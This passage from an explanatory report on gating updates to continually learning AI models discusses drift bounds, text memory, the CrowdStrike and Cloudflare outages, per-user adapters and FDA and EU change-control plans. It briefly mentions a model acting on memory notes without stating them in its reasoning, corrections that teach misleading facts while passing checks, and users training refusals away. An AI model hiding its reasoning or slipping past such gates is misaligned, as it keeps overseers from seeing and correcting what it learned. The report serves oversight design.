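The model's behaviour still changed. In one of the 8-billion-weight runs, the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for a text, fell from 67.7 to 54.0, with most of the loss after the first update. A comparison run without the cell limit lost about as much, 14.5 points, although 29% of its weights had left their cells by the end. The comparison is rough, with only one run on each side, but it gives no evidence that keeping the file intact protects the model's abilities.

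An old test report therefore still describes the released file, which the operator can restore at any time, but not the model that users reach once the corrections are active. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that an audit should rerun the behavioural tests on the served weights. They add that a correction can pass the rounding check and still teach the model facts chosen to mislead. For an update gate, the corrections count as served weights, as an adapter does, and the manifest has to list them. The method makes rollback easier and keeps the anchor permanently available, but it doesn't justify testing an update less thoroughly.

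It may also run out of space. On the smaller model, each update used about 15–22% of the remaining room. The operator can restore the room by rounding the current weights into a new 4-bit file. This rounding changed up to 34.6% of the codes, and the new file needs its own test report. It is not yet known whether this cycle can repeat indefinitely, or whether cells can hold skills as well as facts. Most of the results come from single runs. In the research software, serving a corrected model takes twice as long as serving the original.

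### Drift bounds that trigger new tests

A graded gate has to stop lightly reviewed updates from adding up to a large change that never gets a full review. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of its evaluated state, with an automatic re-evaluation if it drifts too far. It doesn't specify the distance, and it acknowledges that none of its proposals is fully developed.

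CodeBot's operator could record the anchor's outcomes on a fixed set of 10,000 requests and order a full evaluation once more than 1% of a later version's outcomes differed from them. If each update changed 0.1% of the outcomes and no outcome changed twice, the eleventh update would trigger the evaluation. The operator should compare each version with the anchor directly instead of adding up the changes, because later updates might reverse earlier ones and keep the difference under 1%, in which case no full evaluation would be needed. As at the offline check, requests for malware need their own limit, because an overall figure can hide a large change among them.

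The preprint *HERD* (2026) builds such limits into training. It sets one budget for drift from the previous checkpoint and another for drift from the original model, much as a gate compares a candidate with both the incumbent and an anchor. Training penalizes drift only when it exceeds its budget, and the penalty grows as the model drifts further.

Preventing drift is better than discovering it later, but the gate still needs its own set of requests, hidden from the learner. Even with these requests, a drift bound is a sound way to decide when a full evaluation is due but a poor substitute for one, because it detects only changes that appear on the chosen requests and does not distinguish improvements from harm.

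### Keeping the weights fixed and learning in text

The remaining rule doesn't need most of these measurements, because the system stores what it learns as notes in plain language. In the most favourable design, the model must issue an explicit command to write a note and reasons in text when it uses one. An operator can then see what an update teaches before it takes effect, which is not possible with any measure of weights.

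Early choices may also be hard to reverse. Once developers have built tools for sharing notes between agents and for finding faults by reading those notes, switching to learning in weights would mean giving up those tools. Researchers who favour learning through text see this as a reason to establish it now.

Text memory can gradually become less readable. A system may store notes as lists of numbers instead of words, select them through a search that nobody can follow, or act on a note without mentioning it in its reasoning. Text is also a limited way to learn. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) describe prompt optimisation, in which a second model reads a system's answers and their rewards, then writes better instructions for it. They acknowledge that one prompt can't practically hold every useful strategy, and that the method falls short of reinforcement learning on the weights. Steven Byrnes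 argues that open-ended learning is impossible without changing the weights, though an assistant for ordinary office work may not need open-ended learning.

Text also uses tokens every time a model reads it. On questions about obscure subjects, Liu and colleagues found that models with the facts in their weights needed about 75 tokens per question, while models that looked the facts up needed 90–827. Lookup worked very well when each fact was a separate sentence. When the researchers cut longer documents into pieces, as commercial systems usually do, lookup accuracy fell to 41–74%, compared with 82–90% for models with the facts in their weights.

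A note can do as much harm as a weight update, as the unauthorised change to Grok's prompt showed, so text needs a gate too. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), a preprint, describes one for an agent's written skills. An editing program proposes changes after seeing the agent's errors and some public examples, and only the gate sees the results of private tests. Write π for the share of proposed edits that help, α and β for the gate's chances of accepting a helpful and a harmful edit, and G and L for the average gain and loss. The expected effect of a proposal is

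παG − (1 − π)βL.

If half the edits help, and a bad edit does five times as much harm as a good one does good, a gate that accepts 80% of good edits and 10% of bad ones improves the agent on average. If the gate accepts 20% of bad edits instead, the agent gets worse over time. Readable memory gives approvers better evidence and is the safer default for facts and preferences, but the system that uses it still needs testing.

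### Two fast channels that failed

Makers of ordinary software have long exempted some changes from staged release, usually because the changes contain data instead of code. Two large failures began with such exempt changes, and neither involved a change to model weights.

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program for business computers. According to its preliminary review (July 2024) and *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (August 2024), new versions of the program went through staged testing, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Falcon's machine-learning models were released the same way, but descriptions of new attack techniques, which the company calls Rapid Response Content, went to every customer at once.

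On 19 July 2024, one of these content files crashed Windows computers around the world. Falcon's definition of one detection type listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier content had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program had never tried to read it. The new content required a specific value, so the program tried to read the missing input and went past the end of its list. An automatic validator had approved the file because of a bug. CrowdStrike had also relied on a test of that detection type in March and on later releases that had caused no problems.

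CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices had crashed by then, and many couldn't start up to receive the fix, so people had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike later corrected the validator and made the program check the length of the list. It also began releasing this content in stages, starting with a canary, and let customers control when they receive it.

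Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, uses a machine-learning model to identify requests from bots. A "feature file" lists the traits of a request that the model uses. Bots change their methods quickly, so Cloudflare generated this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the company's report, explains that a change to database permissions made the file list many traits twice. The traffic software normally used about 60 traits and had room for 200. The file exceeded that limit, and the software failed.

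Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so good and bad files alternated, and engineers suspected an attack. Most traffic recovered after about three hours, once they had stopped distributing the files and restored an earlier one. Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as user input, and to add switches that turn off a feature everywhere. After another configuration change caused an outage in December, it announced that such changes would go through controlled rollouts, as its software already did.

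Both companies had good reason to move quickly, since a defence that arrives a day late may be useless. But they based the exemption on file type, and files of both types could crash the program that read them. A few minutes on a small share of machines would probably have revealed either fault, because the machines crashed at once. A graded gate can therefore shorten the canary run for urgent updates but shouldn't drop it. We can't tell from these cases how long the run should be for weights, whose faults seldom cause a crash.

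### Weights learned for one user

Some updates can't have a canary run because they affect only one user. If CodeBot trains a separate adapter for each programmer, an update to Ana's adapter affects only Ana, so it can't be tried on a small share of users first. The same problem could arise in the scenario Chan asks her audience to imagine, in which half of the world's adults have a personal assistant that keeps learning about their lives.

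A single user's requests provide little evidence about her adapter. If she sends 100 a day, it takes about 30 days to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that affects one request in 1,000, and a system that learns daily will have replaced the adapter 30 times by then. Human approval doesn't work either, because a million users would produce a million candidate updates a day, and approvers would have to read private conversations to judge them.

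The operator can test the learning procedure instead. It can run the learner on thousands of simulated users, including some who push against every refusal, and then try a new version of the learner on 1% of real users, which it can't do with an adapter that serves only one person. These tests measure how often the learner produces a bad adapter, but not whether Ana has one. Each new adapter still needs a short automatic test that compares it with the shared base model on a fixed set of dangerous requests. If Ana's new adapter fails, she keeps yesterday's or uses the base model.

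Checks during use can add some protection. Chan describes classifiers that examine a model's activity while it answers and do about as well as language models given the same job, using a fraction of the compute. She says nobody has yet applied them to continual learning, and she thinks they probably aren't enough alone. Rollback is simple for one person but takes up storage. Keeping seven daily versions of a 0.1–0.4-gigabyte correction for each of a million users would take 0.7–2.8 petabytes.

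Combining many users' learning into one set of weights would again let operators test an update on a canary group before releasing it to everyone, but current methods lose too much of what was learned. When Liu and colleagues merged fact corrections from two separate writers, the result kept 86.6% of the facts. With four writers it kept 50.7%, and with eight only 2.4%.

Updates to personal weights are low-risk when they change only something like Ana's preferences in code style, because a bad update affects only her. Updates that weaken refusals can harm other people, and a user who wants malware has good reason to train refusals away. This is the strongest argument for text memory, because Ana can read and correct notes about herself while the weights that control refusals stay the same for everyone.

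### Changes approved in advance

Regulators can likewise approve a procedure and leave the individual changes to the manufacturer, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed for medical software in 2019. Congress gave the agency this power in December 2022 through section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device, and changes that follow an approved plan need no new application.

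In its guidance on such plans for AI software, final since December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers for three parts: a description of the planned changes, an explanation of how they will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each change, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. Manufacturers should also state whether every device will receive the same change or whether devices will adapt to a particular hospital or patient, the medical counterpart of Ana's adapter.

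Under the statute, a later device that seeks clearance by comparison with this one may be compared only with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. A manufacturer therefore can't use a series of small, pre-approved losses to lower the standard for its next product.

Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act makes a comparable exception. A high-risk AI system normally needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. When a system keeps learning in use, changes to it and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as ranking job applicants, and 2 August 2028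 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Under both laws, the provider can skip a new approval but must still test the change. A plan of this kind resembles the specification of an update gate, which sets out the permitted data, tests, limits and rollback. It works for changes that a developer can describe beforehand. CodeBot's operator could write one for teaching the model new versions of known libraries, with fixed limits on any change in refusals. Updates based on whatever users teach the model next month would still need the full gate, because the operator can't describe them in advance.
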